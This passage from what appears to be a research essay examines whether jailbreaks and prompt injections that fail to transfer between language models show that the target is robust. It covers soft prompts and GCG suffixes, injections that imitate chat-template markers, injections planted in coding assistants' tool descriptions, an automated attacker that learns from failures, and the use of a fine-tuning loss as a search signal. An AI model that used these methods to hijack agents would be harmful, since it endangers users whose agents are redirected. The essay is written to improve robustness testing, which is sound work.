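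For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that someone with the weights can feed into a model in place of word vectors. A soft prompt need not correspond to any text. They optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak eight language models. Success on the source model varied widely between runs, but even the effective soft prompts almost never worked on an independently developed model.

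They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently between models, often working as well on the target as on the source. The researchers also compared the models' representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The average was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 models and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

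Images are a less obvious case because they are inputs but reach the language model indirectly. Many vision-language models pass the image through a vision encoder and then a projector, which turns the result into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 such models and found no images that jailbroke them broadly. It did find some transfer between models that started out identical and differed only in later training.

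Gupta and colleagues suggest that an optimized image acts on the language model much like a soft prompt. In support, they optimized text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others, where the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. They also skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimized the projected vectors directly against the language model. Those attacks did transfer, so the projectors had probably prevented transfer before.

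Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. If an attacker optimizes an image's pixels on an open-weight model and the image fails on a closed one, that failure is therefore especially weak evidence of robustness. Attacks written as readable words in a screenshot may transfer more like text attacks. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start, so their explanation may not cover all current systems.

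### Related models and strong attacks

Attack text can transfer between quite different models. *The Trojan Example* (2025) reports that jailbreaks optimized on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o and 96% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But some text attacks are much more specific to the model they were built on. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses the source model's gradients to swap tokens one at a time and usually produces strings that look like nonsense.

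Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimize injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They selected injections across 20 scenarios that had worked at least once on that model, and ran each one six times on every target. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded for injections tailored to one scenario and for reusable ones.

| Model | Tailored injections | Reusable injections |
|---|---|---|
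| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The injections often failed even on Qwen3-4B, the source model. On the larger Qwen models, they succeeded between a third and three quarters as often as on Qwen3-4B. One of those larger models has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so size alone can't explain the failures on other model families. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings are largely specific to a model family. Models in a family tend to share a tokenizer, a message format and much of their training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these. The tokenizer could matter a lot for GCG, which optimizes an exact sequence of tokens, because another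 model may split the same text differently.

GPT-5 is also harder to hijack than Qwen3-4B by direct attack, so some of the gap is a real difference in robustness. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly, using a language model to write and revise the injections, and reusable text succeeded 4.7% of the time. The same method succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, roughly ten times as often. Reusable GCG injections succeeded in 24.1% of runs on Qwen3-4B, while GCG injections transferred to GPT-5 succeeded in under 1%, a difference of more than 24 times. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transfer test greatly exaggerated GPT-5's advantage.

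Attacks don't always transfer between models in the same family. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studies prompts that overload a service by making its model produce extremely long answers. Prompts made for one Llama-based model had little effect on other models in its family, but they transferred strongly to models fine-tuned on the same dataset. For this attack, shared training data apparently mattered more than shared architecture.

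*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides the best evidence that transfer depends on the relation between two models. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open-weight models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both models' representations of 10,000 harmless prompts placed the same prompts close together. This measure ignores rotations, so two networks that differed only by a rotation, as in Gupta and colleagues' calculation, would count as identical. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Jailbreaks that worked more strongly on the source model were also more likely to transfer, much as an adversarial image that goes well past one model's decision boundary is likely to cross another's.

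Angell and colleagues then changed the source and left the target alone. They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the source on them, along with examples of the source's own refusals. In one case, this raised the similarity between the models from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks from the retrained source transferred better than those from the original. The target's robustness hadn't changed, so a low transfer rate at the start had partly reflected the choice of source.

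Ball and colleagues looked for the properties of an attack that predict transfer. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes, strings added to the end of a harmful request, on each of four open-weight models. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" $v$, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If $a$ is the activation for a harmful request and $a_s$ the activation after adding suffix $s$, the suffix's push away from refusal is

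$$\Delta=(a-a_s)\cdot v.$$

Within a single model, suffixes with a larger push were much more likely to work on requests they had not been optimized for. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 to 37, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was optimized for explained less than 5% of the variation.

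The evidence on transfer between models is much thinner, because Ball and colleagues tested only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama, the same kind of asymmetry as in the Arena. A larger push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, multiplying the odds by about 4, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to find a pattern. When the researchers changed GCG to favour a larger push, success across requests on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

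So a suffix may fail because it doesn't push the target model far enough from refusal, and a model that needs a larger push is more robust in that respect. It is unclear how far this applies to hijacking. An agent would readily do many injected tasks, such as marking an email as read, if the user asked, so refusal may have little to do with whether the agent obeys the injection. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tested agents.

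### Message formats and prompt layout

An agent's model reads text in a particular format, and an attack that imitates the wrong format may fail for that reason alone. The markers that separate the developer's, the user's and the tools' text make up the model's chat template, and each model family has its own. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested injections that imitate these markers, so that a planted instruction appears to come from the user or the developer instead of a tool. They tried seven templates on six open-weight models, with a few combinations missing. These are their success rates on InjecAgent, a public set of hijacking tests:

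| Target model | Plain text | Its own template | Most effective other template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.6% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.3% | 40.5% |
| Grok 2 | 16.4% | 16.6% | 12.8% |

Attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded more than half the time when they used its own template, but almost never when they used plain text or other models' templates. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 have similar templates, and attacks that used either one's template worked well on the other. Across models, Chang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the imitated template was more similar to the target's own. The attacks still did better than plain text when a tenth of the template's characters were changed at random.

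The templates of closed models are secret, but an attacker can guess at them from the same company's open-weight models. On AgentDojo, another public set of agent tasks, plain-text injections hijacked GPT-4o 6.4% of the time, compared with 40.1% for injections that imitated the template of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss. Imitating the template of the open-weight Grok 2 raised the rate for Grok 3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Imitating Google's Gemma 3 template raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%.

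The rest of the agent's prompt can matter just as much. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked coding assistants, which are agents that write code and run commands on a programmer's computer. They planted the injection in a tool's description, which the agent reads no matter what the user asks for. They used leaked prompts to simulate five commercial assistants, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet, and optimized an injection for each.

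On the simulated version of GitHub's Copilot, the attack succeeded in 85% of test cases with Claude. Replacing Claude with another model and changing nothing else lowered the rate to 0% with GPT-5, 1% with Grok 4 and 0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the simulated version of Cline, another coding assistant, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with both Claude and GPT-5, so the Copilot result did not show that GPT-5 was immune.

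Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between models to Copilot's prompt, which puts all the tool descriptions on a single line. They think the injection depended on how Claude read that line, and that other models read it differently. Their data suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The success rate of a handwritten attack they used for comparison also fell, from 78% on the simulated Copilot with Claude to between 0% and 1% with the other models, even though no automated search had tuned that attack to Claude. The other models may have had trouble using any tool described in that layout, in which case the low rates would reflect confusion rather than caution. Measuring how often the modified agents completed ordinary tasks would help settle this.

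The injections' average success rate also fell from 87% on the five simulated assistants to 50% on the commercial versions. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the companies' defences and to differences between the simulations and the real products. To the extent that the defences caused the drop, it is evidence about the robustness of the whole product, but not about the model inside it.

### What the target is able and inclined to do

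A model may escape hijacking because it completes few tasks of any kind, as Llama 4 Maverick may have in TRAP. The attacker's task can require several tool calls with exactly the right arguments, and a weak model may get these wrong even if it tries to obey. Plain-text injections hijacked Llama 4 Maverick 50.1% of the time on InjecAgent but only 1.0% on AgentDojo, where Chang and colleagues found that it completed only 22.8% of ordinary tasks without an attack. Hofer and colleagues suspect that the small Gemma 3 model resisted their attacks partly because it was bad at using tools.

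*The Trojan Example* shows how to tell whether a model refused a harmful request or was incapable of fulfilling it. Jailbreaks optimized on stronger models such as GPT-4o succeeded only about 17% of the time on Llama 3 8B. One judge checked only whether the model had refused, and another assessed the answer itself. Llama usually had not refused, but its answers were too poor to count as harmful. Jailbreaks optimized on Llama succeeded 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an attack fails because the model is incapable, the protection may disappear when the developer releases a more capable one.

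Other failures do reflect resistance. Hofer and colleagues found that injections that simply claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders and continue with the user's task, which explains why many attacks developed on weaker models fail on it. The injections that did hijack GPT-5 looked like ordinary parts of a document or presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task.

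GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to. This stopped the attack in the tests because nobody answered. In real use, the protection would depend on whether the user noticed something wrong. In one test involving a bill, GPT-5 said the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but it had already included the attacker's payment details in its plan.

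The table below lists these causes and whether a failed transfer due to each one is evidence that the target is robust.

| Cause of the failed transfer | Example | Evidence of robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack acts on the source's internal representation | Soft prompts and optimized images | No |
| The attack was weak or unreliable on the source | An image that barely crosses the source's boundary | No |
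| The models differ in training data, tokenizer or learned features | GCG strings from Qwen3-4B tried outside the Qwen family | No, only of a difference |
| The attack imitates another model's message format | GLM-4.5, hijacked at most 0.3% of the time with other templates and 57.2% with its own | No |
| The target reads the agent's prompt layout differently | The simulated Copilot after its model was replaced | No |
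| The target can't carry out the planted task | Llama 4 Maverick on AgentDojo | No, and a more capable version may be easier to hijack |
| The target asks the user before acting | GPT-5's requests for more details | Partly, if the user notices the problem |
| Filters or other safeguards surround the model | Possibly the commercial coding assistants | Yes for the product, no for the model |
| The target ignores the kind of instruction used | GPT-5 and blunt claims of authority | Yes, but only against that kind of attack |

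## The argument from failed transfer to robustness

A tester who sees an injection fail on a new model usually doesn't know why it failed. To conclude that the model is robust, the tester needs an argument like this one:

1. The attacks were strong on the source model.
2. They were a fair sample of what an attacker could try.
3. Nothing but resistance explains their failure on the target model.
4. So the target model resists attackers in general.

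The conclusion does not strictly follow even if all three premises are true, because the premises support a claim about the average attack, and robustness depends on the best attack that someone can find. Suppose 300 attacks drawn at random from everything an attacker could try all fail. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of such attacks work. But if 1% do work, someone who tries 100 different attacks has a 63% chance of finding one, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

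The premises are also hard to establish in practice.

### Whether the attacks were strong

An attack that has beaten only an easy source model may be weak. When Hofer and colleagues used a language model to write injections, the search stopped as soon as an injection scored well enough. On Qwen3-4B it often stopped at the first crude command, leaving open whether a subtler injection would also have worked. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) similarly suggests that, among the prompts it tried on closed models, those from more susceptible source models transferred less because they were weaker.

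The optimization method can also be weak. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a version that chose replacement tokens at random instead of by gradient. On two groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The strings that failed on GPT-5 therefore came from a method that did no better than random replacement, even on the source model.

A tester can defend the premise by using only attacks that work repeatedly on a source model that is hard to hijack. This helps, but an attack that works reliably on the source model may still be weak on other models. For example, GCG injections tailored to one scenario succeeded more often on Qwen3-4B than reusable ones did, but the reusable ones transferred better to the larger Qwen models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

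### Whether the sample was fair

Attackers with access to the target keep the attacks that work on it and drop the rest, rather than drawing at random from attacks that worked on another model. Red teamers raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% this way. CAISI found that the red teamers' new attacks, written for a simulated office, also worked in three other environments.

The sample also depends on who or what writes the attacks. Hofer and colleagues ran the same search against GPT-5 with two models writing the injections. Reusable injections succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. A tester who used only GPT-5-mini to write them might have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune.

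Attacks collected because they worked on one model also reflect that model's weaknesses. In TRAP, the benchmark of web agents, Korgul and colleagues found that GPT-5 was most often hijacked by appeals to what other people do or to consistency with earlier commitments, while DeepSeek-R1 was most often hijacked by appeals to authority. A set of attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would contain too few of the attacks that work best on GPT-5.

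The premise is most plausible for attackers who don't adapt. Someone who plants text on a public web page may not know which model will read it, and may copy an existing injection. A varied set of recent attacks is a reasonable sample of what such people try. If all of them fail, that is some evidence of robustness, but only against attackers who reuse old text.

### Whether only resistance explains the failure

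An attack can stop working when the model stays the same but the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, changes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. It took attacks that had succeeded in one harness and repeated them in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) still worked.

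Some of that drop is probably luck, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once. More of it may have occurred because GPT-4o-mini was less competent in the new harnesses. It completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack in the original harness, but only 20.5% in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the repeated cases were a different mix of tasks. Still, the agent may often have failed before it could do what the attacker wanted.

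Resource limits can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models in INFUSE, at 3.2% according to a language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this "should not be read as robustness", because a spending limit had cut its runs short. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs, so refusals explain almost none of the failures. In 639 of the 3,780 runs in TRAP, agents encountered the injection and then used up their 35 permitted steps, apparently because they had got stuck in loops.

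A tester can rule out many of these explanations by using only scenarios that the target completes when not under attack, matching the target's message format, confirming that the agent read the injection, and repeating each run. The target may then still have withstood the attack either because it resists attacks of this kind or merely because it learned different patterns than the source model did. To tell which, the tester has to attack the target directly, and the conclusion then rests on that attack instead of the failed transfer.

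### Equal vulnerability without transfer

The last of these explanations matters because two equally vulnerable models can be hijacked by entirely different attacks. For example, 50 of 1,000 possible injections might work on model A and a different 50 on model B. An attacker who tries the injections on either model in random order, without repeating any, will need about 20 tries on average to find one that works.

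Even an ordinary pair of models could have no weaknesses in common. If each model's 50 weaknesses were drawn at random from the 1,000, this would happen about 7% of the time.

Model B could even be the weaker model. If 200 injections worked on B and none of them were among the 50 that worked on A, every attack from A would fail on B, even though B was vulnerable to four times as many. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but it could happen if the models differed systematically, for instance in the message format that an attack must imitate.

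The example shows that two models can be equally robust even if no attacks transfer between them, but not that this is common. Real models' weaknesses overlap. In TRAP, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell to the same combinations about twice as often as they would have if their weaknesses were unrelated. This overlap means that a failed transfer can be evidence of robustness, but it doesn't settle how strong that evidence is.

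### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to answer. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the target is robust, and $D$ the hypothesis that it is about as vulnerable as the source and merely different. To keep things simple, suppose that these are the only possibilities. After a failed attack $F$,

$$\frac{\Pr(R\mid F)}{\Pr(D\mid F)}=\frac{\Pr(F\mid R)}{\Pr(F\mid D)}\times\frac{\Pr(R)}{\Pr(D)}.$$

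The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the failure was under each hypothesis, and the further it is above 1, the more the failure supports robustness.

Suppose, for illustration, that the target is equally likely to be robust or merely different from the model the attack was built on, and that the attack is 99% likely to fail on a robust target. If it is 70% likely to fail on a merely different one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and a failed attack raises the probability that the target is robust from 50% to only about 59%. If it is 30% likely to fail on a merely different one, the ratio is 3.3 and the probability rises to about 77%.

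How much a failed attack should raise belief in robustness therefore depends largely on how often the attack fails on vulnerable models other than its source, which testers can measure. In the Arena, attacks from Qwen3 VL failed 36% to 75% of the time on the more vulnerable models. If those rates replaced the 70%, one failure would raise belief in robustness to between 57% and 73%.

A failed GCG string is much weaker evidence of robustness. Gemini 2.5 Flash is clearly vulnerable, since INFUSE's attacks compromised it in 23.2% of runs, but Hofer and colleagues' reusable GCG strings from Qwen3-4B failed on it 92.3% of the time. At that rate, one failed string raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to 52%.

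An attack's failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack transfers widely to other models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that jailbreaks developed on a single open-weight model worked at high rates on closed models without changes. If a new model resisted jailbreaks with that record, the failure would be harder to attribute only to differences between the models. It is less clear whether injections can be made to transfer as well.

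The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Attackers broke all 13 models in the Arena, so 50% is a generous starting probability for the claim that skilled people will rarely hijack a new one. If we start at 10% instead, a failed transfer that was 70% likely even if skilled people could easily hijack the model raises the probability to only 14%.

### Ten failures or one

If failures are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. With the 99% and 70% figures, ten such failures would raise belief in robustness from 50% to about 97%.

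But attacks that share a template often fail for the same reason. Let $c$ be the probability that a merely different target is immune to the whole group for a reason unrelated to robustness, such as an imitated message format that it doesn't use. Otherwise, suppose each attack fails independently with probability $g$. The probability that all $n$ attacks fail is then

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ fail}\mid D)=c+(1-c)\,g^{n}.$$

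With the illustrative values $c=0.5$ and $g=0.4$, a single attack on a merely different target still fails 70% of the time. But all ten attacks fail together about 50% of the time, so belief in robustness rises to about 64% instead of 97%. Adding more attacks from the same template can never raise it above 67%, because the probability that they all fail on a merely different target never falls below one half.

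Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent observations a grouped sample is worth. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and the correlation between results in the same group is $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the results of the Arena's 63 nearly identical attacks had a correlation of 0.9, those attacks would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. Dziemian and colleagues traced that group and three smaller ones, 98 attacks in all, to four people, each of whom had written every attack in one group.

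TRAP used each of its 35 templates on 18 tasks. Korgul and colleagues report a 13% attack success rate for GPT-5, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points that assumes all 630 results are independent. If results from the same template had a correlation of 0.3, the 630 results would be equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the margin would be about 6.4 points. Comparisons between models are less affected because every model was tested on the same templates.

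### Attacks chosen because they failed

The 95 attacks that the Arena's organizers released provide no evidence of robustness. The organizers chose them because they had failed on every closed model, so their failure was certain whether those models were robust or merely different from Qwen3 VL, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.

The evidence comes from the full set of 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL. Many of them worked on weaker closed models, but almost none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who sees only the 95 can't work out either result.

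Selection can also make failures more informative. Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5 with attacks chosen because they had transferred well between models. Many of these attacks would probably succeed against a vulnerable model, so their failure is stronger evidence of robustness. Testers who publish failed transfers should therefore say how they chose the attacks and how many they left out.

### What one-way transfer supports

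In the Arena, attacks on Opus 4.5 transferred widely, while attacks on Qwen almost never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues also found that nearly every model was more vulnerable to attacks developed on more robust models. These results fit poorly with the example of two models with separate weaknesses, because attacks between models that were merely different should fail in both directions. Arbitrary differences in tokenizers or message formats would be unlikely to produce such a consistent order across 13 models.

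Much of this asymmetry follows from base rates, but that doesn't refute the ranking. If fewer attacks work on one model than on another, that is a reason to think the first is harder to hijack with such attacks.

A different attacker also produced a broadly similar order. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built PIMiner, an automated attacker that records what worked and what failed. They let it practise on 20 of the Arena's scenarios with four models, then tested it on the other 21, with up to ten tries at each.

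| Target model | Did PIMiner practise on it? | Scenarios broken within ten tries, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (4.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (42.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (61.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 (76.2%) |

PIMiner had practised on Sonnet 4.5 but not on GPT-5.1, yet it broke GPT-5.1 in four more scenarios. Practice therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 ranked below Sonnet 4.5, though a gap that small could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but that gap may be wider because PIMiner hadn't practised on Opus 4.5.

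These results are good evidence for claim 2, that some models are harder to hijack than others. They don't establish claim 3, because the most robust of 13 models may still be easy to hijack. Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest success rate in the competition, at 1.0% of chats, yet PIMiner hijacked it on the first attempt in 6 of 21 scenarios (28.6%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, since many of the competition's chats were exploratory, but the model's high rank was little help in predicting how often a different attacker would succeed.

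A ranking may also change with the agent's software. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this because the models that were hardest to hijack in the original harness did not always lose the largest share of successful attacks when the harness changed. Their data don't show an actual reversal, however. Multiplying each model's original success rate by the share of attacks that survived gives a rough rate for attacks that work in both harnesses:

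| New harness | Model | Original success rate | Share that survived | Rough rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 35.7% | 18.9% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-nano | 11.6% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 21.2% | 9.9% |

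The order within each harness stays the same. But these rates omit any attack that works only in the new harness, and someone attacking Claude Code would look for those attacks.

### Whether failed attacks are safe to publish

Dziemian's claim that the 95 released attacks were "safe to publish" covered only proprietary systems. The attacks had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL, so they may endanger people who use agents built on it. Even for proprietary models, a single failed run per attack doesn't rule out that some of the attacks work occasionally.

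An attacker may also be able to improve a failed attack. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) studied this with image classifiers in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They made adversarial images on local models and tried them on a target model. When an image failed, they used it as the starting point for a direct attack, which repeatedly altered the image and checked the target's response. They compared the number of queries to the target this took with the number needed when the direct attack started from the original image.

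The table shows results for one of the two direct attack methods. The query counts are averages per successful attack and exclude images that transferred immediately. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples.

| Target classifier | Attacks that transferred immediately | Queries from the original image | Queries from the failed attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 62.8% | 3,248 | 770 | 76% |
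| Small photographs, ordinary training | 63.6% | 2,143 | 781 | 64% |
| ImageNet photographs, ordinary training | 3.4% | 45,166 | 31,174 | 31% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 3.1% | 83,042 | 83,806 | None |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 10.1% | 3,117 | 2,997 | 4% |

Only 3.4% of the attacks transferred to the ImageNet classifier, but the combined method eventually succeeded on 98% of the images. The attacks that failed to transfer had still come close enough to help the combined method. A tester who stopped after the transfer test would have badly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

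Failed attacks saved few or no queries against the adversarially trained classifiers. Suya and colleagues suspected that ordinary and adversarially trained models have different weaknesses, so they replaced the local models with adversarially trained ones. For the small photographs, this raised the share of total queries saved, including savings from immediate transfers, from 3.8% to 20.5%. A failed attack is therefore more useful if the local model has similar weaknesses to the target.

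If injections behave the same way, the 95 attacks from Qwen3 VL would help little against Opus 4.5 and more against vulnerable closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this is only an analogy with image attacks, where an attacker can move the image towards a decision boundary in small, measurable steps. There is no comparable measure of distance for a rewritten email. The target in the image experiments also returned numerical scores to guide the search.

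PIMiner provides evidence about agents themselves. After each failed try, it reads its earlier injections, the agent's visible responses and its analysis of what went wrong, then writes a new injection. Its injections succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 6 of 21 scenarios on the first try and in 9 within ten tries, so later tries succeeded in 3 of the 15 scenarios where the first had failed. Some of these later successes may have come from repetition alone.

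PIMiner also learns from failures across scenarios by recording when each type of attack tends to fail, so even a run with no successes improves its notes. When Wang and colleagues removed both the notes from practice and the lessons from other scenarios, the average success rate within ten tries fell by 19.8 percentage points with one attacking model and by 17.8 with another. The removed notes and lessons drew on successes as well as failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the failures contributed. Querying the target models during practice cost about $20, not counting a subscription for the models that wrote the attacks.

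Publishing the 95 attacks may still have been reasonable. Researchers need real examples, the organizers withheld the rest of the set, and a capable attacker can already produce injections that work on open-weight models. But these are arguments that the benefits outweigh a small added risk. Before calling such attacks safe, the organizers could have rerun each one several times on the closed models, then measured whether using it as the starting point for a direct attack took fewer queries than starting from scratch.

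## What the attacker can see: white-box and black-box access

To improve a failed injection, an attacker needs some information about how the target responded to it. PIMiner, for example, read the agent's visible responses. An attacker who had the target's weights could learn far more. One who only copies an injection developed on another model learns nothing about the target before the attack.

### Four levels of access

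Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. At the middle level, often called grey-box access, the attacker can send any input and see both the output and the probabilities of possible tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the output. A pure transfer test gives the attacker even less access, because the attacker prepares the injection on a stand-in model without querying the target.

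| Level | What the attacker gets from the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | GCG strings from Qwen3-4B, tried on GPT-5 |
| 1 | Outputs | Participants in the Arena |
| 2 | Outputs and probabilities | A search that keeps any change that makes the harmful action more likely |
| 3 | Weights and gradients | GCG on Qwen3-4B itself |

Each level includes the options of those below it. Someone with the weights can run the model and read its outputs, and anyone can download a stand-in. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list the testing techniques that each kind of access allows, and every technique that needs only queries is also possible with the weights. If $V_0$ to $V_3$ are a model's vulnerabilities to attackers at each level with the same budget, then

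$$V_0\le V_1\le V_2\le V_3.$$

A low $V_3$ would guarantee that the other three are low, but a low $V_0$ puts no upper limit on the others, even if a transfer test measures $V_0$ perfectly.

The inequalities apply to the best attack available at each level of access, so success rates measured with weaker attacks can violate them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report such cases from Google DeepMind's tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 and tried three attack methods on each. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections optimized against the defended model did worse than injections transferred from the undefended one. An attacker who could query the defended model could also have tried the transferred injections, so the search for injections against the defended model was too weak in those eight cases. Researchers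 who study image classifiers treat such results as a warning sign.

It is also easy to move from level 0 to level 1 without noticing. Angell and colleagues made jailbreaks transfer better by training the source model on the target's answers to harmless instructions, but they had to query the target to get those answers. A company that monitors its service for attacks might see nothing suspicious in such queries.

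### What a closed service withholds

The developer of a closed model usually withholds several kinds of information besides the weights. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that Cohere returned the probabilities of all possible next tokens, OpenAI returned only the top 20, and some other companies returned none. They note that companies had recently started sharing less of this information, which attackers could use to guide a search.

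Chat templates are also secret, but Labunets and colleagues identified Gemini's template markers from Google's open-weight Gemma 2, which uses the same tokenizer. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the leading companies typically hide their models' raw reasoning too. When an injection fails, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a filter caught it or the model ignored it.

An attacker's knowledge of the agent's conversation is separate from their access to the model. Participants in the Arena knew more about each scenario than most real attackers would, although they didn't see the full definitions of the agent's tools. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as the ID of the email that the agent should mark as read. But the participants didn't have the model's weights or probabilities, so their success rates can't serve as an upper bound for an attacker with white-box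 access.

### Fun-tuning: a signal from a closed model

A company can reveal more about a closed model than it intends to. Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training a private version on their own examples. The service reports the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the one the customer wants. Labunets and colleagues showed that outsiders could use the loss reported for Gemini to judge which changes to an injection made the attacker's desired output more likely. In effect, the service gave them a noisy form of level 2 access.

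The researchers started from 40 handwritten injections in PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests, and used an automated search to add text around each one. The model read a document or piece of code that contained the injection. It had no tools to misuse, so an attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted without revealing that anything was wrong. To check whether the loss was helping the search, they also ran it with random numbers in place of the loss.

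| Injection | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten original | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| After a search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| After a search guided by the loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Both searches scored the model's answers after each round and kept the best injection, so the random version was a level 1 attack. With everything else the same, the extra signal added about 21 percentage points on each model. However, swapping tokens at random is a crude way to use a model's outputs, so a better level 1 attack might have narrowed the gap.

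Labunets and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier Google report, in which a search with internal access and 15 million queries produced injections that succeeded at most 9% of the time. They count only 90 queries per injection, but each was a fine-tuning job that scored 1,000 candidates, for a total of 3.6 million candidates across the 40 injections. Google also searched for injections that would work in many conversations, whereas Labunets and colleagues tailored each one to a prompt they already knew. Knowing the conversation may have helped them as much as the loss did.

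The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted the settings that had made the attack possible. OpenAI had tightened a similar setting around January 2025, but the researchers did not know why. Such restrictions don't disable injections that attackers have already found. Injections optimized on Gemini 1.5 Flash also worked 89.0% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the loss contributed little to this, since injections from the random search worked 85.5% of the time.

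### Should secrecy count as protection?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that an attacker knows the system's design. Otherwise, they argue, a test would measure the attacker's limitations instead of the strength of the defence. The principle also makes practical sense for closed models. Thieves might steal the weights, the developer might publish them, or a new feature might reveal more than intended, as Gemini's fine-tuning service did. If a model's safety depended on attackers' ignorance, any of these events could remove that protection for all its users at once.

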